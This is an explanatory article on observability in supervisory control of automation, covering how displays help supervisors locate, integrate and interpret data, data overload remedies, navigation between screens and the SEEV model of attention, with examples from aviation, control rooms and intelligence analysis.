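# Observability of automated systems: how displays help a supervisor locate, integrate and interpret data

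## What observability means for the person supervising an automated system

Observability is how much a display reduces the mental effort of extracting meaning from its data. The term comes from cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines do mental work together. A highly observable display lets the person supervising an automated system grasp what is happening with little of the searching, comparing and calculating that another display of the same data might require.

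Suppose an autopilot is flying an airliner through icy cloud. Ice builds up on one wing, that wing loses lift, and the autopilot counters the roll with slightly more control each minute. The instruments show level wings, a steady heading, an airspeed a few knots lower than before and a control wheel a little off centre. Every reading the pilot needs is on the flight deck, but the pilot still cannot tell what is happening. The flight looks normal until the autopilot reaches the limit of its control and the aircraft starts to roll. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that automation silently compensating for trouble has played a part in several incidents and accidents, and gives uneven lift from icing or engine trouble as its example.

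### The supervisor's job

Engineers call this pilot's job supervisory control. The automation moves the controls from moment to moment, while the supervisor monitors it, directs it and intervenes when needed. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, observe that even with the most sophisticated technology, people usually set the goals, watch for anomalies and act as the backup when automation fails. Some airliners can fly most of a flight and even land without help, but pilots still settle the flight plan, decide whether an automatic landing is appropriate and deal with air traffic control. Nolan (2023), in *How to Make Your Automation a Better Team Player*, describes a similar shift among software operators, who used to change running systems directly and now increasingly build and manage the automation that does so.

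A supervisor works from a mental model, a working understanding of how a system behaves and why. The pilot in the icy cloud needs to know that the autopilot will keep correcting a roll without any announcement, and that it can correct only so much. Such models often have gaps. Airlines told Woods and Sarter that the complexity of the automated flight deck makes it easy for pilots to form oversimplified or wrong models of its modes, the configurations that determine how the automation responds to inputs. Training contributed to the problem, since some departments taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. People in other fields also need to understand the systems they use. In *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) describe interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer.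 The pathologists wanted to know the network's strengths and limitations, its design objective and the kind of data it was trained on.

A mental model changes slowly. What the supervisor knows about this particular flight, at this particular minute, is situation awareness. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from a European aviation project, sets out the standard account by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels:

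- **Perception:** the pilot registers the off-centre wheel and the lower airspeed.
- **Comprehension:** the pilot understands that one wing is losing lift and that the autopilot is making up for it.
- **Projection:** the pilot foresees that the autopilot will run out of control if the ice keeps building.

Situation awareness is a state of the person's knowledge, and observability concerns the work it takes to reach that state. An expert may reach full awareness through a poor display by working harder. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", by which the demands for monitoring, attention and communication all tend to rise together as a situation becomes more unusual, faster or more critical. The extra work a poor display causes is therefore hardest to do in the situations where it matters most.

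### Observability and data availability

Woods and Sarter define observability as "the cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data." Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a study for the US Air Force, use the same words. The authors clearly mean that observability is higher when less work is needed, although the definition, read literally, would give a worse display more observability. They give the small labels that show an autopilot's mode as a case of very low observability, and quote a pilot who complained that changes sneak in unless you stare.

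Both works contrast this with data availability, the mere presence of data somewhere in some form. An engineer can check data availability with an inventory, for example by confirming that the flight deck has an airspeed reading. Assessing observability also requires considering the person who uses the data. According to Woods and colleagues, most accident reports say in some version that all the necessary data was physically there but nobody could put it together. Such a statement describes high data availability and low observability. It is also easy to misread as a charge of carelessness, because an investigator who already knows which readings mattered no longer has to find them.

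That work comes in three kinds, and the iced wing involves all of them.

*Locating* means finding the readings that matter. To do this, the pilot has to look at the position of the control wheel, but has little reason to during a quiet cruise.

*Integrating* means combining readings to learn something that no single reading shows. For example, level wings are normal, and a control wheel slightly off centre may be harmless. Together, they indicate that something is pushing the aircraft into a roll and that the autopilot is counteracting it.

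*Interpreting* is working out what the combined fact means for the task. The resistance might come from ice or from an engine losing power, and these call for different responses. If ice is the cause and more is forming, the pilot has limited time to act.

In practice, locating, integrating and interpreting data overlap, since a pilot who already suspects ice knows where to look. Separating them is still useful because a design can improve one without improving the others. A bright, well-placed indicator of wheel position would make the reading easy to locate, but the pilot would still have to integrate it with the level wings and interpret the combination as a sign of ice.

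How much work a display leaves its reader also depends on who is reading it. Woods and colleagues illustrate this with a computer printout from a radio observatory in Ohio that was searching for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. In August 1977 the astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote "Wow!" in its margin beside the characters 6EQUJ5. The printout had 50 columns, one for each radio channel, and every 12 seconds the computer printed one character per channel to show how strong the signal was above background. Digits stood for themselves, and letters stood for numbers from 10 up, so A was 10 and B was 11. The six characters therefore stand for 6, 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5. This rise and fall matched the pattern that a fixed point in the sky would produce as the Earth's rotation carried the telescope past it.

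The sheet is a jumble to anyone unfamiliar with it. Ehman knew the code, knew that years of printouts had shown only weak random noise, and knew what he was hoping to find. The layout also helped, because parallel columns let a practised eye scan for a break in the pattern. Observability in the human factors sense is therefore a relation between data, observer and context, and calling a display observable makes little sense without saying for whom and for what task. Even a single reading has context sensitivity, meaning that its interpretation depends on other data, past events and the observer's goals. Woods and Sarter add the demanding test that a good set of displays should help people notice more than they were looking for.

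### The same word in control theory and in software

Two neighbouring fields use the word differently, and readers who come from either can easily talk past a human factors specialist.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced observability to control theory around 1960 as a yes-or-no property of a system and its sensors. Suppose a list x of n numbers, called state variables, describes the system's condition and changes according to dx/dt = Ax, where A is a fixed matrix. The sensors deliver y = Cx, where C is another fixed matrix and y often has fewer entries than x. The system is observable if a record of y over some period is enough to determine x completely.

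The test for this comes from differentiating the outputs. Since y = Cx, the first derivative of y is CAx, the second is CA²x, and so on, and each derivative adds equations for the same unknown x. Stacking the matrices C, CA, ..., CA^(n-1) gives a single matrix. If it has rank n, meaning that it has n independent rows, only one x fits the equations, and the outputs determine the whole state. Further derivatives would add nothing, because A^n is always a linear combination of the lower powers of A.

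A moving object with only a position sensor is a simple example. Its state variables are position and velocity, so n = 2. If the velocity is constant, A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the position sensor gives C = (1, 0), so CA = (0, 1). The stack has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are independent, so its rank is 2 and the velocity can be recovered even though no instrument measures it. A system with only a velocity sensor would fail the test, because the rows would be (0, 1) and (0, 0), the rank would be 1, and the object's position could not be calculated from the readings.

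Suppose a person has to use the position readings of a vehicle approaching a docking port. A column on the screen lists its distance every five seconds: 412, 399, 386 and 373 metres. To find the closing speed of 2.6 metres per second, the supervisor has to subtract neighbouring figures and divide by five. Dividing the remaining distance by that speed shows that the vehicle will arrive in a little under two and a half minutes. Kalman's test does not account for the effort of this arithmetic, but that effort is what matters to a supervisor with ten other things to watch. A sloping line on a graph would remove much of this work.

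Mathematical observability still limits what display design can do. If the sensor outputs do not determine the system's state, rearranging them on a screen will not help, and the supervisor needs another sensor or some other source of knowledge. Even when the outputs do determine the state, the display must still help the supervisor locate, integrate and interpret the data.

In software operations, observability usually means telemetry, the data that running programs emit about themselves. Engineers divide it into metrics (numbers sampled over time, such as an error rate), logs (time-stamped records of events) and traces (the path of one request through many programs). A team can have all of this, with good tools for searching it, and still not understand an outage, so the everyday software sense is often closer to data availability. *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf*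 (2023), a blog post, argues that every observability solution contains an implicit model of the system and another of how the operator perceives and thinks. Its author had never seen cognitive systems engineering explicitly mentioned in this context and thought the field was largely unknown in the technology world. That is one practitioner's impression, and Nolan's talk, which borrows the field's phrase "team player", suggests that some of the ideas have crossed over. The software sense is also widening, as *Watson* (2024) proposes "cognitive observability" for insight into the reasoning of agents built on language models.

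### From control rooms to automation that people can redirect

The human factors sense of observability grew out of problems in control rooms and cockpits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, one operator spoke of wanting to throw away the alarm panel because it had given no useful information. Through the 1980s and 1990s, as airliners gained computer screens and more independent automation, researchers studied pilots in simulators, surveyed them and collected their incident reports. Woods and Sarter conclude from this work that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding with the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected (an "automation surprise"), not by reading the displays, even though data on the automation's state was available.

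Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned these findings into two design requirements, observability and directability. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and can relate both to the condition of the process it acts on. Directability means that users can redirect the machine's activities fluently when they see a need to intervene. They base both requirements on the argument that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative machines, although failures in such systems are usually attributed to human error.

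In later work, Johnson and Vera limit observability to the past and present and use a separate term, predictability, for the future. They also make both properties mutual, so a machine should be able to observe its human partner. Separating the terms helps designers who need a checklist, and SafeTeam describes a design method for working out who must observe, predict and direct what. For a supervisor, the wider meaning in Christoffersen and Woods is more natural, because knowing what the automation is doing now is of limited use without some idea of what it will do next.

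Observability helps a supervisor little without directability, the ability to guide what the system does. Woods and Sarter write that users who can only watch might be able to say what is wrong with the machine's solution but could influence it only by taking over manually. Suppose a planning program proposes a flight route, and the dispatcher sees at once that one leg crosses a storm the program has underestimated. If the dispatcher can only accept the route or plan the whole flight by hand, a good display is of little use. With better directability, the dispatcher could rule out that area and let the program rework the rest.

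Woods and Sarter argue that all-or-nothing control, in which either the machine or the person does the whole job, fails in two ways. Either the machine works without using what the person knows, or the person takes over as the situation deteriorates and loses the machine's help. They cite earlier work in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation that found this a poor form of cooperation. They recommend control at several levels of detail, so that a user can specify one part of a solution exactly or make a broad correction to its course, but they admit that this is difficult to design.

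Software incident reports give a rough idea of how often people have to step in. Nash (2024) searched a collection of more than 10,000 reports for terms connected with automation and narrowed 459 matches to a final set of 189. Humans had to intervene in 75% of the incidents that involved automation. This suggests that a supervisor will usually need some way to act once a problem is serious enough to report. The figure excludes faults that automation fixed before anyone wrote a report, so it doesn't measure how reliable automation is overall.

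A supervisor may not switch the automation off even when that option is available. Woods and Sarter describe pilots who persisted too long with a mode that was not working when they could have controlled the flight path more directly. When asked why they had not turned it off, such pilots might answer that it "didn't do what it was supposed to", so they kept trying to make it do what they had programmed.

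## Why adding data to a display fails

When a supervisor misses something important, engineers often add more to the screen, such as another sensor reading or alarm. These additions seldom help as much as the engineers hoped. The fullest explanation is in a 1998 report by Woods and colleagues, which draws on earlier studies of space shuttle mission control, airliner flight decks, nuclear emergency centres and anaesthesia equipment. They restated the argument in a 2002 journal article.

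Computers have made far more data available, but people's ability to interpret it has grown much more slowly, if at all. Nearly everyone who works with such systems agrees that access to more data is a benefit in principle, yet they struggle to find what matters to them. This has been called the data availability paradox. Each new sensor adds data that might be worth knowing, but it also gives people more to look through. The economist Herbert Simon described the scarce resource as attention rather than information.

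### Three accounts of data overload

People who complain of data overload can mean different things by it, and each meaning suggests a different cure.

According to the clutter account, the screen shows too much data, so designers should show less. This view shaped guidelines for computer displays in the early 1980s. Designers asked how much data a person can take in at once, and one guideline recommended lighting 18% of the screen's pixels. Woods and colleagues think it is misleading to ask about a maximum rate, because people facing a complex problem reorganise it, share out the work and build up expertise. Jerry Ehman's skill at reading the observatory's printouts is one example of such expertise.

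On the workload account, people have too many items to examine in the time available. This matches the experience of many intelligence analysts, who once read every report that looked relevant and now have to choose which of thousands to open. The obvious cure is software that searches, sorts or raises alerts, but it also creates work, because users have to learn how it selects items, judge when to rely on it and deal with its messages.

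One explanation is that people often cannot know in advance which data will matter. The pilot in the icy cloud did not know. A supervisor who did would only have to find the right readings, which is easier but can still be hard. The proposed solution is to organise the data so that the significant parts stand out even when nobody has predicted which they will be.

All three accounts can be true of the same control room. The last matters most to the argument because the usual fixes for the other two depend on it. Someone has to decide which data are unimportant before removing them or programming a computer to do so.

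### How context changes what a message means

That decision is hard because data are context-sensitive. Woods and colleagues give the example of a message from an industrial plant that valve X is closed. On its own, the message gives only the position of one component. Its significance can grow, change or disappear depending on what else the operator knows.

| What else the operator knows | What the message now means | What the operator might do |
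|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Valve X is closed | Nothing yet |
| The valve should be open in the current mode of operation | A component is in the wrong position | Open the valve |
| Reservoir H gets material through this valve, along path A | The plant has lost one way of filling the reservoir | Restore the path, or plan without it |
| The plant is trying to fill the reservoir now, and the flow is below target | The supply is failing | Repair the flow, or cope with a low reservoir |
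| Another path is available, or the reservoir's level is unimportant at present | Little of consequence | Attend to something else |

No single colour or priority for the message would suit every row. The readings the operator needs also change from row to row, so always printing the same few beside the valve would not solve the problem.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on the operator's current hypothesis. When all seems normal, an alarm is a sign that something has started to go wrong. An operator who is already diagnosing a fault may take the same alarm as evidence for or against a suspected cause, or as a prompt to think of other causes. During a repair, it may mean that the diagnosis was wrong, because the plant is not responding as it should. Even software with access to every sensor in the plant would lack this part of the context unless it also had information about what the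 operator was thinking.

Shortly before the Apollo 11 mission, flight controllers learned of a set of program alarms that the spacecraft's computer could show to the astronauts. Some alarms came from trivial problems, and others called for abandoning the Moon landing at once. Memorising the code numbers was not enough, because a single number could stand for many different things, so the controllers wrote themselves small rules. They could ignore certain alarms that occurred once, or that kept occurring while the other indicators looked healthy. Other alarms justified an abort the first time they appeared, and some did if they kept occurring while the other indicators looked bad. During the descent the astronauts reported code 1202, and mission control first responded by asking what a 1202 was.

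These rules show that people can sometimes write context down in advance. Each one combined a code with its recent history and the state of other instruments, and a display could have done the same. Woods and colleagues call this technique "sharpening" and recommend it where engineers understand well how context affects meaning. But such rules cover only the situations their writers thought of.

### How the common remedies break down

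Most attempts to fix data overload work around context. Woods and colleagues call these attempts "finesses" and acknowledge that they can reduce a problem to a size that experienced people can handle. They also report that designers of alarm systems had tried all the methods below, with minimal success.

#### Showing less

The simplest remedy is to remove data that seldom matter, but this fails when they do matter. Operators reportedly find one nuclear accident scenario difficult because the critical reading is usually unimportant.

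Data can also become important after a filter would have removed them. In 1997, during the civil war in Zaire, Laurent Kabila unexpectedly emerged as the leader of the rebel forces. Earlier reports about him would have seemed minor, but his old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda later helped explain his rise.

Designers often try to avoid this problem by moving the less important data to another screen instead of deleting it. The total amount of data stays the same, and the operator has to do more work to reach it. Suppose a plant has 60 readings on one crowded screen, and a designer spreads them over six screens of ten. An operator who wants to compare a flow on one screen with a level on another must remember that the level exists, find its screen and keep the flow in mind on the way there. Sixty readings form 1,770 possible pairs, and only 270 of those now share a screen, so the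 other 1,500, about 85%, require a switch. Most pairs are of no interest, and a sensible designer keeps obviously related readings together, but context sensitivity means that the designer cannot foresee every comparison an unusual fault will call for. This has been described as a consequence of the keyhole effect, the difficulty of seeing a large body of data through a small screen.

#### Ranking by importance

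A designer can also keep all the data and sort it into two or three fixed levels of importance, with the top level displayed most prominently. But importance can change with the situation, and the same message about valve X belongs at the top in one situation and at the bottom in another. A fixed ranking forces the designer to compare very different kinds of data and to favour some situations over others.

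A display is meant to help users notice which data might be relevant. Developers tend to answer that users can always call up the lower levels when they need them, but users have no reason to do so unless they already suspect the data there are relevant.

#### Letting software select

A more ambitious remedy is a program that works out what is important at each moment. The program needs a model of how importance depends on context, and Woods and colleagues argue that such a model can only be approximate in any non-trivial setting. The program is therefore liable to fail in circumstances its designers did not consider.

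Diagnostic programs of the mid-1980s also ran into data overload. In earlier versions, people had chosen the significant findings and typed them in. When engineers connected the programs directly to live sensors, the programs began a full diagnosis of every change in the readings and quickly bogged down. The significant data still had to be selected, so engineers added an earlier stage of processing that picked out the events worth diagnosing. This stage needed a model of which changes to expect, given the influences then acting on the plant. The program could skip an expected change, but a reading that stayed still when it should have moved might call for a diagnosis.

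The supervisor must also attend to another source of messages, often at the busiest time. AI-written summaries are a recent form of software selection and raise the same question of how the software decides what to leave out.

#### Ordering by statistical similarity

Programs that handle collections of text commonly count words and use the counts as a substitute for meaning. Search engines have ranked documents this way, and some programs have drawn maps that place documents with similar vocabulary close together. But words and concepts match poorly. ESA can stand for the European Space Agency or the Environmental Services Association, and "failed" and "exploded" may describe the same rocket launch.

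This complaint applies less now, because search methods that use language models recognise synonyms much better than word counts did. Two other objections in Woods and colleagues still apply. The first is that if users cannot tell why one document ranks above another, they may have to look through the whole list in case something important is near the bottom. Many prefer to sort by date or source, because they know what those orders mean.

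The other objection is that squeezing four or more dimensions into a two-dimensional map can put two documents side by side when they are far apart in the full set of dimensions. Readers naturally assume that documents shown close together are related.

### When more marks reduce clutter

Showing less data often fails, but showing more can sometimes work if the extra marks organise what is already there. Woods and colleagues take this idea from the psychology of perception. In 1923 Max Wertheimer described standing at his window and seeing a house, trees and sky. He wrote that he could, for theoretical purposes, count 327 nuances of brightness in the view, but he did not see them separately because perception had already grouped them into a few objects.

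A rule about the percentage of lit pixels therefore uses the wrong measure. The number of objects and relationships that the display forms matters more to a reader, and extra marks can lower that number by tying scattered elements together. Edward Tufte, a writer on the design of graphics, holds that clutter is a result of bad design, not a property of the information.

In air traffic control, for example, two aircraft are in conflict only if they come too close in both altitude and position, so a controller has to look for a relationship between two symbols. *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues* points out that the symbols are often all the same size and shape, which gives the controller no visual guide to altitude. The controller may have to examine every pair, and with 20 aircraft there are 190 pairs. If colour divided the aircraft evenly into four altitude bands of five,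 each band would contain 10 pairs, and the controller could begin with those 40. The paper cites a 2000 experiment by Remington and colleagues in which colour-coding altitude improved conflict detection.

Advocates of sparse displays had advised designers to use few colours, so the result fits the argument for organisation. Colouring by band also carries a risk, because two aircraft just above and just below a boundary would have different colours and might look unrelated, even though they could be on course to collide. Marks that organise data make some relationships easier to see and others harder, so the designer has to choose the grouping to suit the task.

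Tufte's "micro/macro" displays reduce this risk by keeping individual elements visible within the larger pattern. Woods and colleagues give the example of a display for planning medical evacuations by air. Each patient has a separate mark, and together the marks show the whole schedule, so a planner can see bottlenecks and still follow one patient's journey.

### Five constraints on any solution

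Woods and colleagues turn the diagnosis into five constraints that any cure for overload should satisfy:

- **Selection should emphasise some data without discarding the rest.** They contrast a spotlight with a filter. People need to remain aware of the data outside the spotlight so that they can shift their attention when circumstances change or when they discover a mistake.
- **Organisation must precede selection.** Attention can pick out an object only if the display has already formed one. Computer systems tend to organise data in units that are convenient to collect and store, which rarely match the objects and events that matter in the work.
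- **The solution must deal with context.** A display can show a reading beside related values, or show how far it departs from the plan or from what is typical.
- **Observability requires more than data availability.**
- **The data need a conceptual space.** This is a frame of reference in which position has meaning, so that "near" and "far" correspond to something in the work. Several frames usually apply to the same data, and users need ways to move between them.

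Selecting data helps more when the display has already organised it. Suppose a program highlights the five most abnormal readings in a plant. If the display lists readings by sensor number, the operator sees five separate abnormalities. On a diagram arranged by the route that material takes through the plant, the same five might lie in a row just beyond valve X, where the operator could recognise them as a single blockage.

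This approach also requires knowledge in advance. Woods and colleagues say that designers must know which relationships, events and contrasts are informative in which contexts. A designer who cannot predict the important readings might fail to predict the important relationships too. But many relationships are more stable than priorities. The level in reservoir H rises when more flows in than out, whether or not anybody currently cares about it, and a display built on a model of the process can use that fact in every row of the valve table. This argument is weaker for intelligence analysis, where nobody has a comparable set of laws for rebel armies or governments.

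Proponents of new representations acknowledge further weaknesses. Each representation has to suit one particular setting, so success in one does not carry over easily to the next. When data are uncertain and the consequences are serious, experts tend to go back to the raw figures. Designers may also base a display on a model that does not fit the operator's situation.

### Experiments on crowded displays

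Most of the evidence for the diagnosis comes from case studies. These show in detail how a remedy fails in a particular control room, but they are a poor guide to how often a simple filter works well enough that nobody studies it. Experiments that vary what is on the screen help fill that gap, and their results are more favorable to simple filtering than the diagnosis is.

*Data Base Overlay in Electronic Map Design* reports two experiments in which participants answered questions about maps with different levels of clutter. One used aviation maps showing traffic, weather and terrain, and the other used battlefield maps showing troops, roads, rivers and terrain. The experiments compared five formats: one that overlaid all the data, two that split the data into separate small or large maps, one that added highlighting, and one that let participants declutter the map interactively. Response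 times rose linearly with clutter. Highlighting generally helped, but the interactive format had a drawback.

The straight line supports the clutter account. Additional data slowed people down, so removing data that are irrelevant to the question should help them answer faster. The other two findings agree with Woods and colleagues. Highlighting emphasises data without removing any, and the interactive format's disadvantage is what one would expect if operating the display is itself work. However, the participants knew what to look for because they had a question to answer. The experiments therefore show how clutter slows people who already know what they need, but do not address the problem of unknown significance.

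Researchers are still working out how to measure clutter, though they no longer rely on the share of lit pixels. In *A Model of Clutter for Complex, Multivariate Geospatial Displays*, Lohrenz, Trafton and colleagues note that clutter affects how well people search for targets. They propose a "color-clustering" model of clutter and compare its output with people's ratings of how cluttered a display looks. The model and the experiments with maps are consistent with the claim that a raw count of lit pixels is a poor measure of clutter, but they do not support dismissing clutter as a mistaken idea.

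The strongest case for letting software select which data to emphasise comes from naval air defence. St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, asked 27 experienced US Navy users to monitor a crowded airspace in a realistic simulation and respond to significant threats. An algorithm continuously assessed every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25% compared with a display that dimmed nothing. The benefit was especially large for threats in more peripheral locations.

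The users distrusted the algorithm and spot-checked its assessments, which the researchers considered appropriate. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats, but they acted on their judgements sooner. All but two preferred the decluttered display, although preference is weaker evidence than response time. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, argue that users and designers also prefer highly realistic displays on which people perform poorly.

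This result contradicts the claim that software selection always fails. The algorithm's constant revision of its assessments helps explain why the method worked, as does the users' experience and knowledge of what kind of thing they were looking for. Most importantly, the dimmed aircraft stayed in their proper places on the screen, where users could check them. The design therefore satisfies the constraint that selection should emphasise without discarding. The experiment does not prove that constraint, because it compared dimming with a full display and not with removing low-threat aircraft. The average gain in speed is also weak evidence of how well the method would handle a kind of threat that the algorithm's designers never imagined, which is where Woods and colleagues would expect trouble.

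The closest evidence on tasks in which people do not know what to look for comes from a simulation with intelligence analysts. In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) asked ten professional analysts to explain the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and its immediate impacts. The analysts worked to a deadline on a subject outside their expertise. They could search about 2,000 text reports by keyword or browse them by date and title. The researchers had classed nine of these reports as high quality.

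Every analyst began with a query and quickly narrowed it, mostly by adding keywords, and all of them missed some of the nine documents. The researchers then compared four analysts who had relied on at least some of the high-quality documents with four who had relied on none. The two groups had similar experience, about 11 years on average, and covered a similar number of points in their briefings. The four who relied on weaker documents made six inaccurate statements, and one of them blamed a mechanical fault for a failure that software had caused. The researchers report no inaccurate statements from the other group, but their list of errors includes one.

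A reasonable search term can hide later corrections. Three analysts included "1996", the year of the accident, in their queries, which gave more weight to reports from that year without excluding later ones. Between 14% and 27% of the documents these analysts retrieved dated from after 1996, compared with 33% to 44% for four analysts who left the term out. Some early reports contained errors that only later ones corrected. For instance, the accident destroyed a set of research satellites called Cluster, and two analysts reported that the Cluster programme had been cancelled, when it had later been fully reinstated.

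Patterson and colleagues show that professionals can narrow a search so far that it excludes the documents they most need, which supports the warning about selecting too early. The study is weaker evidence for the rest of the diagnosis. Nobody repeated the task with 200 reports instead of 2,000, so the deadline or the unfamiliar subject might have caused the misses as much as the quantity of data did. The more accurate group also spent more time and opened more documents, and analysts generally seemed to recognise a high-quality document once they had found it. The workload account would predict all of this. The groups were too small to separate the effect of too little time from the difficulty of knowing what is significant.

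An experiment could separate them by independently varying how much data people have and whether they know beforehand which data matter. Woods and colleagues describe scenarios that would suit tests of the second variable. They suggest testing whether a design broadens people's search, draws their attention to important data they did not know to look for, and helps them revise a judgement when new information contradicts it. They consider it particularly hard to help someone notice an update that overturns an earlier report.

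## Locating data: navigation, attention and alarms

A supervisor can miss a reading because it is on a screen that nobody has open, or because it changes while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. Designers address the first problem by making displays easier to navigate and the second mostly by adding alarms, which can become another large body of data to search.

### Moving between screens

A plant's control system may have hundreds of displays but room to show only a few at a time. Because of this keyhole effect, operators have the added task of navigating to a reading and then finding their way back. Woods and colleagues report that users got lost in large networks of displays and options.

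People under pressure often avoid navigating. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room*, followed anaesthetists as they took up a new computerised monitor for heart surgery. The monitor offered many windows and arrangements, but the anaesthetists tended to set up one arrangement before the busy part of an operation and leave it alone, giving up most of this flexibility.

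In 1984 Woods introduced the term "visual momentum" for how well an interface helps a person follow a change from one view to the next. He took the idea from film editing. An audience that has seen the outside of a house can follow a cut to its kitchen, but without that earlier shot they have to work out where they are. When visual momentum is low, an operator has to do the same at every change of screen. Woods and Watts (1997) discuss ways to increase visual momentum in their chapter *How Not to Have to Navigate Through Too Many Displays*.

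The plant with 60 readings spread over six screens can illustrate the main techniques.

An overview display shows the whole plant in little detail and stays visible while the operator works on one part. It should show the plant's condition as well as its layout. An operator can use a menu of six screen names to find a reservoir's readings, but an overview that shows the reservoir filling too slowly also gives the operator a reason to check them. Map designers have put the practical limit on the difference in scale between overview and detail at about 25 or 30 to one. Beyond that, the area shown on a detail screen is tiny on the overview.

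Landmarks are features that an operator can recognise in more than one view. If reservoir H has the same distinctive outline on the overview, the supply screen and the drainage screen, the operator can use it to get oriented after switching screens. Overlap between adjacent views also helps with orientation. A road atlas repeats a strip of each page on the next, and the supply screen could likewise end with the valve that begins the reservoir screen.

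Fixed positions let people use spatial memory: they learn where things are with little deliberate effort and can then go straight to them instead of searching. A list that re-sorts itself by urgency makes this learning useless. When searching a collection of a few hundred items, people take about as long overall with everything laid out in fixed places as with the items divided into pages, but the fixed layout lets them return more quickly to items they have already visited. Supervisors go back to the same readings many times a shift, so they stand to gain more than a first-time user.

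Placing screens side by side removes some of the navigation. One monitor showing ten readings lets the operator compare 45 pairs at a glance, and a second monitor raises that to 190. Because the operator can choose any two of the six screens, they can view any of the 1,770 possible pairs together. Comparing readings on three different screens still requires memory.

The techniques sometimes conflict. A "fisheye" view enlarges the part the user selects and shrinks everything else, which keeps the surroundings visible but moves things from where people learned to find them. Designers have to decide whether visible surroundings or familiar positions matter more for the job. The same choices arise on a single screen, since Bennett and Flach (2012), in *Visual Momentum Redux*, extend visual momentum to links between screens, within a screen and within one display. They consider the idea well received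 but under-appreciated. Visual momentum has no standard unit, so a designer who wants to know whether a new layout has more of it must measure something else, such as how long people take to find a reading.

Software teams have this problem too, often with metrics in one tool and logs in another. *Why you can't buy an observability solution off the shelf* calls for high visual momentum so that operators can move fluidly between data sources. One simple way to do this would be to link an error graph to the logs for the same program and the same ten minutes. Without that link, an engineer has to re-enter the program and time range by hand during an outage.

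### What control rooms lost with the wall panel

Older control rooms didn't have this keyhole effect because each instrument had a fixed place on a long panel, where operators could read it without having to call it up. An experienced operator could recognize a pattern of lights from across the room. A change in the corner of the eye could attract an operator's attention even when they were busy. Operators could also tell what a colleague was examining by where the colleague stood.

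When engineers moved the instruments onto a few monitors, they gained trend graphs and calculated values, and could revise displays without rewiring a wall panel. But operators who had been able to scan the instruments in parallel now had to view them page by page. They could no longer notice a change on a page that wasn't open, and two operators sitting next to each other could be looking at different parts of the plant without realising it.

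The old panels could make data hard to locate. After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the President's Commission found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. It described the panel as huge, with hundreds of alarms and little sign of modern information technology. A permanently displayed reading is always available, but on a panel that size the operator still has to walk to it or pick it out from its neighbours. Many newer control rooms therefore combine the two approaches, with individual workstations facing a large shared overview.

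### A model of where people look

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of how people distribute their gaze over a workspace. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe the four influences as additive, each with its own weight. The attraction of an area can therefore be written as:

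A = sS − fF + xX + vV

S is salience, or how strongly the area stands out from its background. F is the effort of shifting attention to the area, which rises with the distance between displays. X is expectancy, which is high for an area where things change often. V is value, the priority of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to it. The lowercase letters are weights. Dividing one area's attraction by the total for all areas gives a simple estimate of its share of looks.

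Suppose an operator watches the level in reservoir H and several other areas whose attractions total 24. All weights are 1, and the level reading has an expectancy of 3 and a value of 4. Moving the reading changes only its salience and the effort of reaching it.

| Where the reading is | Salience | Effort | Attraction | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the main screen | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 8/32 = 25% |
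| On a second monitor, always visible | 2 | 4 | 2 − 4 + 3 + 4 = 5 | 5/29 = 17% |
| On a second screen that the operator must open | 0 | 6 | 0 − 6 + 3 + 4 = 1 | 1/25 = 4% |

The reading is as important in the last row as in the first, but the supervisor looks at it about a sixth as often in the last row, because opening the screen takes effort and a closed screen has no salience.

An extended version of the model, N-SEEV, predicts whether people will notice a particular event. The version that Wickens and colleagues tested assumes two looks a second and counts an event as missed if no look reaches it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 looks. If each look in the example were independent, the chance that all 15 would miss the reservoir reading would be about 1% on the main screen, 6% on the second monitor and 54% on the closed screen. Real looks are not independent, and opening a screen takes longer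 than half a second, so the 54% figure is probably too low.

The model has predicted real eye movements fairly well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots spread their attention in a realistic Boeing 747 cockpit. In a simpler experiment on noticing changes in mode indicators, the correlations for speed and accuracy were above 0.95.

Unexpected events are a harder test. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 simulator studies in which pilots encountered surprises such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. On average, the pilots missed 32% of these events, including 39% of those inside the cockpit and 29% of those visible through the window. The N-SEEV model's predictions for six conditions had a correlation of 0.73 with the observed miss rates, and all six were within 14 percentage points of them.

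Six points are not many, and some of the pooled conditions differed in more than one way. Wickens and colleagues also acknowledge that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was its good fit to data. The simulator figures do not give a rate for real flights. In the accident reports the researchers examined, the pilots had nearly always detected the problem eventually, but often nobody could tell how long it had taken.

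The pooled studies also show that a display can attract too much attention. Making one area more attractive leaves a smaller share of looks for the others. Some cockpits have a "highway in the sky", which shows the planned route as a path to follow. Pilots using one missed 55% of highly surprising events outside the window, while pilots without one missed 33%. A head-up display, which projects flight data onto the forward view, reduces the effort of looking between instruments and the outside world, but pilots missed 36% of outside events with one and 27% without.

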